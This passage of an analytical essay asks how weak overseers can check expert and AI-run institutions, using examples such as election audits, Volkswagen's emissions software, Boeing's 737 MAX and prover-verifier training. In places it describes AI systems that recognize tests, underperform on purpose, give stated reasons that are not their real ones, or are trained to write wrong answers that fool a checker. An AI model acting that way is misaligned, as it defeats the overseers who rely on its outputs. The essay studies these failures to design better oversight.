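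Now suppose that the agency's decisions are all correct except for ten, which somebody has rigged. A sample of 299 has only a 0.3% chance of including any of the ten. For a sample of n decisions, the chance of missing them all is about

(1 − n/1,000,000)¹⁰.

This falls to 5% when n is about 259,000. Reading that many cases would take one person more than 20 years of full-time work.

Both calculations assume that the checker recognizes every wrong decision it reads. In the math experiments, one weak model rejected only 17% of a stronger model's wrong answers. A checker with that success rate would need to sample about 1,760 decisions to have a 95% chance of catching an error when 1% of decisions are wrong. If ten of the million decisions were rigged, the checker could read all million and still have a 16% chance of missing all ten (0.83¹⁰), even if its misses were independent.

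A group looking for a few rigged decisions would do better to start with people who have reason to complain. A patient who was wrongly refused an injection knows which case to examine, just as Google knew which name to look for in the certificate logs. This works less well for favors. If an official rigged ten building permits for friends, the friends would have no reason to complain, and the neighbors might not know anything was wrong.

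### Why elections need only small samples

Election officials can check the result of a large election with a small sample of ballots. The statistician Philip Stark introduced this method, the *risk-limiting audit*, in 2008, and Colorado carried out the first statewide ones in 2017. Officials decide how large a chance of confirming a wrong winner they will accept, then check ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If the evidence stays too weak, they count all the ballots by hand.

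Suppose machines count a million ballots and report 550,000 votes for one candidate and 450,000 for the other. One misread ballot can change the lead of 100,000 by at most two votes, so if the reported winner did not win, the machines must have misread at least 50,000 ballots, or 5%. Officials draw ballots at random and compare each paper ballot with the machine's record of it. If at least 5% were misread, the chance that 59 in a row would match is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. So 59 matching ballots are enough to confirm the winner at a 5% risk limit.

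The sample is small because the claim is about a total. Ten misread ballots could not change this result, so the audit does not have to find them. If the lead were only 10,000 votes, 5,000 misread ballots could reverse it, and officials would need 598 matches. An agency can similarly claim that fewer than 5% of its denials were wrong. Confirming that claim would be useful, but a patient would learn very little from it about whether their own denial was right.

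The audit also depends on paper ballots that exist independently of the machines. Voters can check their ballots before casting them, and officials must keep them secure afterward. The machines' records must be final before anyone knows which ballots the audit will draw. Colorado officials choose the starting point for the random selection by rolling ten-sided dice in public. In the Medicare example, the medical file at the doctor's office could serve as the paper ballot. Comparing it with the contractor's copy would show whether the contractor had left anything out, though deciding whether the patient needed the injection is harder than reading a mark on a ballot.

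### What the law requires institutions to record

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically while they run. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits and those that help judges apply the law. Providers and the organizations that use their systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Providers must also give regulators access to the logs when regulators request it and explain why.

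These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including benefits and courts. For AI that is part of regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make the systems they already use comply.

Six months is short compared with the time it took to uncover past failures. Michigan's MiDAS system accused people of fraud for about two years, and sub-postmasters fought over Horizon for nearly two decades. The Act also does not require institutions to publish fingerprints of their logs or give copies to anyone else, so regulators will often have to trust that institutions have kept the logs intact.

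People in the EU already have some access under data-protection law. In February 2025, in a case about someone refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that people in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data. A company that wants to keep details secret must give them to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose. This could help someone challenge a decision about them, but it doesn't give a citizens' group the right to the full list of decisions, which it would need to draw a random sample.

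## When have less expert overseers caught the failures of expert institutions?

Less expert overseers have caught the failures of expert institutions mostly when they could measure the results themselves or examine the raw data. They have done much worse when they depended on the institution's own staff to tell them what mattered. Many corporate frauds come to light because an employee reports them, and an AI-run institution may have few employees left to report fraud.

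### How a novice can choose between experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree about something the layperson cannot judge. For example, a patient's doctor may say she needs a spinal injection, while a clinician at the Medicare contractor says she does not. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she could use, any of which can mislead her: the two experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials and other assessments by people qualified to judge them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

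The arguments are hard for her to use because she may not know whether their medical claims are true or support the conclusion. Goldman thinks she can still learn something from how the exchange goes. If the doctor answers every objection and the clinician answers none, that is some evidence that the doctor knows more. But he warns that quick, smooth replies may come from good coaching. Such replies are an even worse guide to how much an AI model knows, because models can write fluently about almost anything.

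Agreement from a second expert helps only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Let H be the claim that the patient needs the injection, and suppose that doctors X and Y both endorse it. Their opinions multiply the odds of H by

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

Here P(X | H) is the probability that X endorses the claim if it is true, and P(Y | X and H) is the probability that Y then endorses it too. Suppose each doctor endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and H starts at 50%. X's endorsement multiplies the odds by 4, which raises the probability of H to 80%. If Y judges independently and also endorses the claim, the probability rises to 94%. If Y repeats whatever X says, the second fraction is 1 and the probability stays at 80%, however many such followers X has. It also stays at 80% if Y follows X only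 some of the time, as long as Y is equally likely to follow X when X is right and when X is wrong. Ten copies of one AI model are close to being ten such followers, so their agreement adds little evidence.

Credentials have a similar weakness. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have learned the methods and beliefs those experts already accept.

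Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of company-sponsored ones. In the patient's case, however, both sides have something to gain, since the contractor earns a share of the savings if she does not get the injection and the doctor earns a fee if she does. A bias shared by a whole profession is even harder for her to notice.

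Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because some claims that only experts can judge today will later be obvious to everyone. Few people can work out whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but anyone in the city that day will know. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have knowledge that others lack. The same is true of a mechanic whose repairs work, because with so many possible repairs, a guess is unlikely to succeed.

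But novices can rarely get the records they need. Goldman notes that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. Some decisions also never produce a visible result. If the contractor refuses the injection, nobody sees how the patient would have done with it. Successful appeals provide a record only of denials that patients contested.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two approaches to choosing between experts: assess the issue yourself, or assess how reliable the experts are. Goldman and his successors chose the second because training gives experts a large advantage on the issue. The overseers who caught Volkswagen used the first, by finding a part of the issue they could settle with a measurement.

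### A road test of Volkswagen's diesels

In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could run cleanly. It planned to test diesels sold in the United States, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the West Virginia University engineers who did the work. The university team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000 (slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

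Regulators normally tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed schedule of speeds. The university team put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on ordinary roads in California. According to the ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*, one car also covered nearly 4,000 kilometers, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the three also went through roller tests at the California regulator's laboratory.

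Five investigators at West Virginia University measured emissions from Volkswagens on the road. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The government's own checks on cars already in use had not indicated a problem. The investigators delivered their results to the International Council on Clean Transportation in May 2014, in Thompson, Carder and colleagues' *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014).

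Volkswagen had written software that recognized the laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. An outsider would have found it very difficult to discover this by reading the engine's code. The university team did not need to read the code, because the law limited what came out of the exhaust pipe, and they could measure that. Their equipment did not have to be especially accurate either. The lowest of these readings was five times the limit, so even if the equipment had shown twice the true amount, the car would still have been emitting two and a half times the limit.

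The road tests did not show why the cars polluted so much. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and announced a voluntary recall in December 2014. California's regulator then tested repaired cars, found that they still emitted too much, and joined the federal Environmental Protection Agency in refusing to approve the company's next diesel models. On September 3, 2015, more than two years after the road tests, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the California regulator that they had used the software. A small team had found the discrepancy, but getting an explanation required regulators with the power to keep cars off the market.

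The engineers in West Virginia specialized in measuring emissions, although they knew far less than Volkswagen about how its cars worked. They also benefited from a test that the cars could not recognize, which mattered too with AI models trained to underperform. An outsider who sent made-up cases to a benefits agency would need its software to treat them exactly like real ones, but a capable system might detect the difference.

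### What an editor found in the raw data

Access to raw data can make as much difference as an independent measurement. John Carlisle, an anesthesiologist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, checked all 526 randomized trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, he had a spreadsheet with each patient's measurements. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle 2020) reports false data in 67 of these 153 trials (44%) and in 6 of the 373 trials without a spreadsheet (2%).

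This comparison may exaggerate the value of the spreadsheets, because at first Carlisle asked for them only when a trial looked suspicious. In early 2019 the journal began to request them routinely from authors in the countries that submitted the most manuscripts. Trials from mainland China allow a fairer comparison. Before the change, he had spreadsheets for 8 of 47 trials and found false data in 4 of the 47 (9%). Afterward, he had them for 48 of 49 and found false data in 23 (47%). The quality of submissions could have changed too, but probably not by that much in so short a time.

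A typical paper summarized five measurements taken before treatment, such as age and height, in ten averages and standard deviations, while the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. Carlisle colored the cells by value in Microsoft Excel, sorted the rows in different ways and looked for repeated sequences. He could rarely tell whether any single number was false, but he could see patterns that real patients would be very unlikely to produce. In one trial with 536 rows, he found copied blocks when he sorted the rows by age, height and weight. Finding them took more patience than medical knowledge, and he spent over 24 hours on that spreadsheet.

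A summary is sometimes enough to reveal problems in a study's data. One manuscript without a spreadsheet reported 32 counts of patients, such as 26 out of 100 with no nausea, and every count was even. If odd and even counts were equally likely and independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 2³², or about one in four billion. Checking many summaries from the same person can also reveal problems that a single summary would not. In 2012 Carlisle examined the published trials of a single researcher and found that random assignment of patients was very unlikely to have produced the figures. An investigation followed, and journals retracted 172 papers, according to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*.

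Most outsiders, however, cannot demand the raw data. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, 2024) found that identifying problematic trials often depends on individual patient data, which is often unavailable after publication. An editor can refuse to publish a trial until the authors supply this data, but a reader who becomes suspicious a year later can only ask for it.

Carlisle worked alone (Ioannidis, 2020) and had no answer key. He acknowledges that his judgments about which trials were beyond repair were opinions. He sometimes found false data only on the second or third look, and he wondered whether he had searched harder in trials from countries he already distrusted. The true rate of false data could therefore be higher or lower than he reported.

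He also could do little about what he found. Universities and regulators often failed to investigate, and authors could submit a rejected trial elsewhere. At least 24 of the trials with false data later appeared in print. Three of these were in *Anaesthesia* itself, two of them after their authors had corrected what the editors thought were minor, honest errors.

Carlisle also points out that authors could run his tests on their own data, authentic or not, before submitting it. In one of the trials he caught, the authors said a medical student had made up the numbers. An AI system could probably make up a spreadsheet with no copied blocks and realistic final digits, so these checks may become less effective as AI improves. Records from the hospitals that treated the patients would be harder to fake, because somebody else holds them.

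### Errors that expert reviewers missed

Reviewers with the necessary expertise can still miss errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers and tested 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some reviewers between papers, either in person or with a self-taught course, made little difference.

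This experiment measured what reviewers missed, unlike the NeurIPS comparison of two committees. If each reviewer had an independent 29% chance of finding any given error, three reviewers would all miss it about 36% of the time. The real figure would vary by error. Reviewers most often found biased randomization, in which researchers do not assign patients to treatments fairly. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject the paper. Other errors, such as those about the study's context, were harder to find, and extra reviewers might mostly find the easy ones again.

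These errors were in the papers, so the reviewers did not need Carlisle's spreadsheets to find them. The reviewers may have done worse than Carlisle partly because they had to judge the whole paper, from design to conclusions, while Carlisle looked specifically for false data. Bianchi and colleagues' AI checker, which caught 60% of planted errors, also had a narrower task, but it was tested on different papers and errors, so the two rates do not show that it was better than the *BMJ*'s reviewers. A qualified reviewer's approval is still weak evidence that a paper has no serious errors.

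### Boeing employees who checked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX as safe in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, false readings from a single sensor activated MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down. Most of what follows comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

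The FAA authorizes some Boeing employees to check on its behalf that a design follows its rules. These representatives can know much more about a plane than the agency does, and some of them noticed the danger in MCAS. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures", meaning failures of one of the two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air. In 2016 one raised concerns about false sensor readings and MCAS activating repeatedly. Boeing did not properly address the 2016 concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.

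Four representatives also knew that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the situation "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA, although Boeing had no legal duty to disclose the result.

Asking what happens when one sensor fails takes far less ability than designing an airliner. A Boeing employee did ask, but the answer stayed inside the company. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported perceiving "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. WISeR has a similar weakness, because the clinicians who must review each denial work for the contractors.

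The FAA's own staff often did not know which questions to ask. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016 two Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the plane's tail surface at low speed. Hours later, the FAA agreed to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash.

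The Transportation Department's inspector general found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had just 47 employees, according to the trade publication World of Aviation. More staff might have helped, but someone would still have had to tell them that MCAS had changed.

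Having experts was not always enough either. The House committee describes cases in which FAA managers overruled technical specialists at the agency who had judged a Boeing design unsafe or against the rules. One case concerned lightning protection on another plane, the 787. A more capable checker would have made no difference there, because the managers already had their specialists' advice and did not follow it.

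### Employees, auditors and fraud

Whistleblowers supplied some of the evidence for the committee's report, including Boeing's survey of its representatives. Another insider, Ed Pierson, was a senior supervisor at the factory that built the 737 MAX. In June 2018, before the first crash, he wrote to the program's general manager to warn him about production pressure and safety. They met five weeks later, but Boeing continued to increase production. Pierson's concerns were about manufacturing and the crashes involved a design flaw, so acting on his warning might not have prevented them.

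Employees also play a large part in exposing corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They credited employees with 17% of detections, the media and industry regulators with 13% each, auditors with 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, with 7%.

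The gap is wider in *Occupational Fraud 2024*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners on 1,921 cases in which people defrauded their own employers. Tips revealed 43% of these frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. External audits uncovered 3%, although more than 80% of the organizations had them.

These figures do not mean that employees are better investigators than auditors. An external auditor tests a sample of the accounts to judge whether the financial statements are broadly accurate, and can easily miss a fraud that is small relative to the company. An employee may see a false invoice during ordinary work. Audits may also prevent some frauds, and neither study could count the frauds that nobody discovered.

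Rewards and penalties affect whether employees speak up. US law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers. These rewards matter most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. Most of the employees the researchers could identify said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities.

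Neither study considers what would happen if AI systems replaced these employees, so this is an inference from their figures. Employees' tips uncovered more than a fifth of the frauds in the examiners' report. If the employees were gone and nobody reported in their place, those frauds would have to be discovered another way or remain hidden. Kulveit and colleagues make a related point about governments, which have to consider that human soldiers may refuse orders.

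The more people know about a fraud, the more likely it is that someone will report it. Suppose 50 employees know, and each has an independent 2% chance of telling an outsider. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If AI replaces 48 of them, the chance falls to about 4%. Fifty copies of one model would not restore the 64% chance, even if each had a 2% chance of reporting, because copies that receive the same information will tend to make the same choice, like Goldman's followers.

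A model that reliably reported fraud would do better than the 50 employees, and it would have no job to lose. It could also compare thousands of invoices that no single employee would see together. But the institution would choose the model, write its instructions and decide where its reports went. A manager who wanted to hide something could switch to a different model, whereas replacing 50 people who know about a fraud is slow and gives each of them a reason to talk.

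### How far the human record applies to AI

The record of human institutions leaves out the failures that nobody caught. Volkswagen sold the rigged cars for years, and the study that exposed them began as an attempt to show how clean diesels could be. Nobody knows how many similar frauds were missed because no one ran such a test. The known cases can show what made some checks work, but not how often weak overseers succeed.

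The capability gaps were also small. Volkswagen's engineers and the university team had similar training, and the FAA employed its own aviation engineers. None of the producers was as far ahead of its checker as a leading AI model is of a small model on a laptop. A wider gap would affect some of these checks more than others. A more capable engineer could still defeat a measurement of nitrogen oxides only by recognizing the test or interfering with the equipment. Carlisle's search for copied numbers relied on people faking data carelessly, which a more capable producer could avoid. The arrangement at Boeing failed even though the FAA could understand the danger once somebody explained it.

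Human overseers could also question the people involved. Courts and legislatures can put witnesses under oath, threaten them with prison for lying, and compare the accounts of people who had no chance to agree on a story. The House committee held five hearings, conducted about two dozen interviews and obtained some 600,000 pages of records. An outsider could question an AI system far more often than any human witness, if the institution allowed it. But the system's explanation might not describe what produced its decision, and the threat of prison would not deter it from lying. Investigators could still question the people who run the institution, but those people might not know what had happened if AI did most of the work.

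## Can institutions be made to produce work that outsiders can afford to check?

Institutions could produce much of their work in a form that outsiders have the time and money to check, but they have little reason to do so unless they are penalized for unsupported decisions. A check that takes little ability can still take more hours than anyone will pay for, and AI makes this worse by producing work faster than people can review it. One remedy is to require whoever produces the work to give reasons that a weak checker can test. This works better for decisions that follow from written rules and recorded facts than for decisions that rest on judgment.

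### Why unchecked work pays

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which automation keeps getting cheaper while checking stays expensive. In their model, a firm automates a task when AI costs less than a worker's wage. It can afford to check the result when a check costs less than the most it is willing to pay. They write the cost of a check as

wage × waiting time / experience.

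The waiting time is how long it takes to find out whether the result is good, and experience is the checker's practical knowledge. A programmer learns within seconds whether code runs, but a mistake in a company's strategy may take years to show, and someone has to be accountable for the outcome until then.

The *verifiable share* is the share of tasks that firms both automate and can afford to check. Suppose an agency has ten tasks and automates the six that AI does more cheaply than staff. If it can afford to check four of those six, the verifiable share is 40%, and another 20% of tasks are automated but too expensive to check. If AI becomes cheaper for all ten tasks but checking costs stay the same, the verifiable share may remain at 40% while the share that is automated but too expensive to check rises to 60%.

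Catalini and colleagues expect firms to automate the unchecked tasks anyway, because the firm keeps the savings while other people bear much of the harm. For example, suppose 5% of a Medicare contractor's denials are wrong, and checking a denial costs $30 and catches any error. If each wrongful denial costs the contractor $200 and does $2,000 of harm to the patient, a check saves the contractor only $10 on average, so it has no financial reason to check, even though a check prevents an average of $100 of harm to patients. The contractor would start checking only if each error cost it more than $600. Catalini and colleagues therefore favor liability rules and compulsory insurance, which make firms pay for more of the harm they cause.

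They also expect experienced checkers to become scarcer. Junior staff gain experience by doing routine work, which AI is taking over, and the corrections that senior staff make become training data for the systems that replace them.

### Whether checking has to take human time

The model's pessimistic conclusion depends on checking remaining tied to human time, but software already checks formal proofs without anyone having to read them. Catalini and colleagues do allow for AI checkers, which become cheaper as computing does, but argue that these create false confidence because they share the producer's blind spots. They assume this effect is large but do not measure it. Goel and colleagues found that different models' mistakes overlap, which is a reason to choose AI checkers carefully but not to give up on them. AI checkers cannot remove the wait for some results. An AI model can read a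 denial letter in seconds, but it may take months to find out whether the patient got worse.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company that had too much work to review. In June 2025 the company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output with AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 code changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The total number of changes roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half.

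The company coped mainly by handing review to AI. The share of changes that a colleague reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. With three times as many changes, the number no colleague reviewed would have risen about ninefold. Colleagues also commented on only 21% of changes, down from about 39%.

Even so, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is encouraging for AI checkers, since a sudden collapse in quality would probably have raised that share. But developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, and He and colleagues point out that the measure misses many defects, as well as code that has become harder to maintain. The company also wanted its code to work, whereas a contractor that profits from wrongful denials has less reason to choose an AI checker that finds them.

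The same shift may be happening in AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations and found that human review tended to fall as evidence of automation increased. Among contributors who appeared to operate fleets of AI agents, the share of changes reviewed by another person fell from about 50% in early 2024 to less than 30%. The evidence is weaker for other contributors. Their changes were less likely to get a human review if they showed traces of AI, but the difference disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor.

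### A flood of bug reports

A checker can run out of time even when each claim is fairly easy to test. A small team maintains curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, and for years the project paid rewards to people who reported security flaws. In 2025 the team began to receive large numbers of AI-written reports about flaws that did not exist. People could produce these reports with little effort, but the maintainers had to investigate each one before dismissing it.

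The project's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried several ways to stop them. According to LWN, a news site that covers free software, he required people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports, people stopped admitting it. Banning them did little good because they could open a new account the next day. The project ended the rewards at the start of February 2026.

Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the junk reports were no longer a problem by April. Ending the rewards may have helped, but AI tools had also improved, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The workload still grew, because reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Between 15% and 16% described a real vulnerability, so the team had to read six or seven to find one. Stenberg later noted that each report now runs to hundreds of lines. Stenberg's June 2026 update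 lists four AI tools that the team uses to review curl's code, but people still had to decide which reports mattered and make sure that the fixes worked.

The team accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg described the break as a relief with almost no downsides for the people involved, though it was too early to rule out that attackers had benefited. A permanent halt would have been dangerous. In October the team prepared a release that fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including one it rated high severity, a rating it had used only twice since 2021.

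Each correct report may be easy to confirm, as Christiano expects, but a team may still receive more reports than it can check. An institution could overwhelm a regulator in the same way by answering each question with thousands of pages of plausible justification.

### Training a strong model so that a weak one can check it

One way to make each check easier is to train the producer to write work that a weak checker can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with grade-school math problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They used repeated rounds of training with a strong model, the prover, and a verifier that had taken about a thousandth as much computation to train.

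1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. In a "helpful" role, the prover earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
3. In a "sneaky" role, the same prover earns rewards for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
4. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training material, so that tricks that worked in one round are less likely to work in the next.

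The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. A prover trained only to get the right answer solved many more problems than the original model, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable. People made nearly twice as many errors judging them as they had with the original model's solutions, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). With prover-verifier training, people became faster and more accurate from round to round at judging the helpful solutions. By the end they did about as well as they had with the original model, so the method kept solutions readable while the model got much better at math, but did not make them more readable than before.

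Training the prover for readability improved its accuracy only about half as much as training it for correct answers alone, a shortfall researchers call the *legibility tax*. It solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% when trained only for correctness, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*.

Kim and Lee try to avoid the loss by dividing the work between two models. The solver learns only to find the right answer. The translator learns to rewrite the solution in a form that a small verifier can check, while keeping the solver's answer. In their test, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. A single model they trained in roughly the older way was right 22.3% of the time, though this may be partly because it could not reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee did not test whether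 people found the translations easier to check.

Neither study went beyond school math, and both needed problems with known answers. The sneaky role is also hazardous because it teaches a model to write errors that are hard to spot. In a small test with some design flaws, people became worse at catching the sneaky solutions as training went on. But a regulator could train its own sneaky model to write convincing wrongful denials, use them to strengthen a public checker, and then require contractors to write letters that the checker can follow. The regulator would need a supply of cases that independent reviewers had already decided.

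### Making the producer carry the burden

An institution needs an incentive to make its work checkable if doing so reduces accuracy or costs money. The law could provide one by making unsupported decisions invalid. US law already does this in part. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before ending their benefits, and that the decision-maker should state the reasons and evidence for the decision. Under the *Chenery* decision of 1943, courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave for it, so government lawyers cannot later defend it on other grounds.

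An AI-run agency's payment software could enforce the rule by ignoring any refusal without a checkable reason. Applicants could then send back work they cannot follow, as Christiano advises. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's conference organizer similarly rejects any schedule that has not passed enough checks. The law would also have to say what happens when support is missing, and it could do so in a way that makes the party holding the records lose by withholding them. An applicant might receive provisional payments until the agency justified its refusal, while a chemical plant would stay closed until it supported its safety claims.

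Penalizing claims that fail a random check gives a producer a reason to be careful even when most of its work goes unchecked. Suppose a contractor gains $100 from each wrongful denial and a regulator checks 2% of denials. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, one model rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. If the regulator's checker recognizes 68% of the wrongful denials it examines, each wrongful denial has a 1.36% chance of being caught, and the penalty must exceed about $7,400 to make them unprofitable. If it recognizes only 17%, the penalty must exceed about $29,400. A larger penalty can make up for a weaker checker, as long as the contractor can afford to pay it.

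But large penalties make false alarms expensive. If the checker wrongly flagged 5% of sound denials, a contractor that issued 100,000 of them would face 100 false accusations, or $2.9 million in fines. Experts should therefore review each flagged case before the regulator imposes a fine. With the weak checker, they would still read only about 100 cases instead of 2,000.

The penalty in Medicare's WISeR pilot is much smaller, since a lost appeal costs the contractor only its payment for that case. If one in ten wrongly denied patients appeals and wins, the contractor keeps its payment for the other nine. To make wrongful denials unprofitable, each lost appeal would have to cost the contractor at least ten times that payment.

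Affected people also need a right to challenge decisions, because they may know facts that no random check would uncover. The same right could extend to rival experts, such as a competing contractor or a doctors' association. They could serve as the strong critics that weak judges needed in the debate experiments, and a reward for successful challenges would give them a reason to look for errors. Such rewards could bring a flood of poor challenges, as happened with curl. A refundable deposit might deter these better than a ban, because someone who opened a new account would still have to pay it. Affected people should not have to pay a deposit. But the rules could require every challenger to name the line of the decision they dispute and the evidence against it, so that challenges are easy to check too.

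### What these rules could cost

Some good decisions have no simple explanation. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognizing a face, which people do easily but can hardly justify in words. An experienced caseworker may likewise sense that a document is forged. The agency could still use that suspicion to decide which files to investigate, as long as any refusal was based on what the investigation found. Some results also don't need an explanation. Catalini and colleagues note that people can use AI to work out how a protein folds because they can check the answer without knowing how the AI reached it. The refusal of a benefit can't be checked that way, so the case for requiring reasons is stronger there.

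Delay can also do harm. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to final approval than other changes of similar size. An agency's software could write its reasons almost instantly, so most of the wait would come from checking them. Where mistakes are easy to correct, the agency could act first and let others check afterward. In an emergency, such as a food poisoning outbreak at a restaurant, a closure order could take effect at once and lapse after a few days unless the agency supported it.

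A harder problem is that the stated reason may be valid without being the real one. Kirchner and colleagues' training helps a checker confirm an answer but does not show how the model reached it. Kim and Lee's translator writes its justification after the solver has already answered. This may not matter for a single refusal. If an applicant's income is above the limit, the refusal is correct whatever prompted it. But an agency's software could single out one neighborhood and search its residents' files until it found a missing document in each. Every refusal would pass its check, and outsiders could discover the pattern only by finding that the agency had approved people elsewhere whose files lacked the same document. The agency would have to give reasons for approvals too, or at least open a random sample of them to inspection.

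Competition may also lead governments to waive the rules. Catalini and colleagues describe two countries competing to have the more capable AI. If safety work slows progress, each has a reason to cut it, whatever the other does. Something similar can happen inside a single firm. Toward the end of He and colleagues' study, the company began letting AI approve some changes without human review. A legislature could make such waivers harder by applying the same rule to every contractor and writing the consequences into law, so that an unsupported refusal lapsed automatically. This would probably work better for a benefits agency, which has no foreign rivals, than for an army or an AI company. A later legislature could still repeal the rule or cut the checkers' budget.

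### A benefits refusal, line by line

Suppose a state applies the earlier payment rule ($500 a month, minus 30 cents for every dollar of income above $200) to people looking for work. Applicants must also make "reasonable efforts" to find a job or better-paid work unless one of six listed exemptions applies. Under the law, a refusal takes effect only if it comes with a derivation that cites a rule or a record for every step. The agency refuses an applicant with two part-time jobs and sends the following derivation.

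| Step in the refusal | How to check it | Does the check settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The formula was in force in April | Look up the published rules | Yes |
| The applicant earned $1,200 from a shop and $750 from a warehouse in April, or $1,950 in total | Compare the figures with the pay records | Only if the records are complete and the agency has read them correctly |
| $500 − 0.3 × ($1,950 − $200) = −$25, so no payment is due | Repeat the sum | Yes |

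A small program could check the rule and the arithmetic for every refusal. The applicant notices that the $750 from the warehouse covered two months of equal work, which the program missed. April's income was therefore $1,575, and the correct payment is $87.50. The error would have been much harder to find if the letter had given no reason except that the applicant's income was too high.

The agency turns down another applicant, who has no income, because three job applications in a month are not "reasonable efforts". The derivation lists the three applications and gives the reason each of the six exemptions doesn't apply. Because the law has a fixed list of exemptions, a checker can compare each one with the records. If the law also exempted people with "other good cause", a checker couldn't confirm that the applicant had none by going through a list.

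The step from three applications to "not reasonable" is a judgment. The derivation helps the applicant by showing which step to dispute, but it cannot show that the agency judged correctly. The legislature could instead require five applications a month, which anyone could check, but that rule would treat a carpenter in a town with two building firms the same as an office worker in a large city. Alternatively, the legislature could leave the standard open and require the agency to name an official responsible for the judgment and to cite similar cases, including any it decided the other way.

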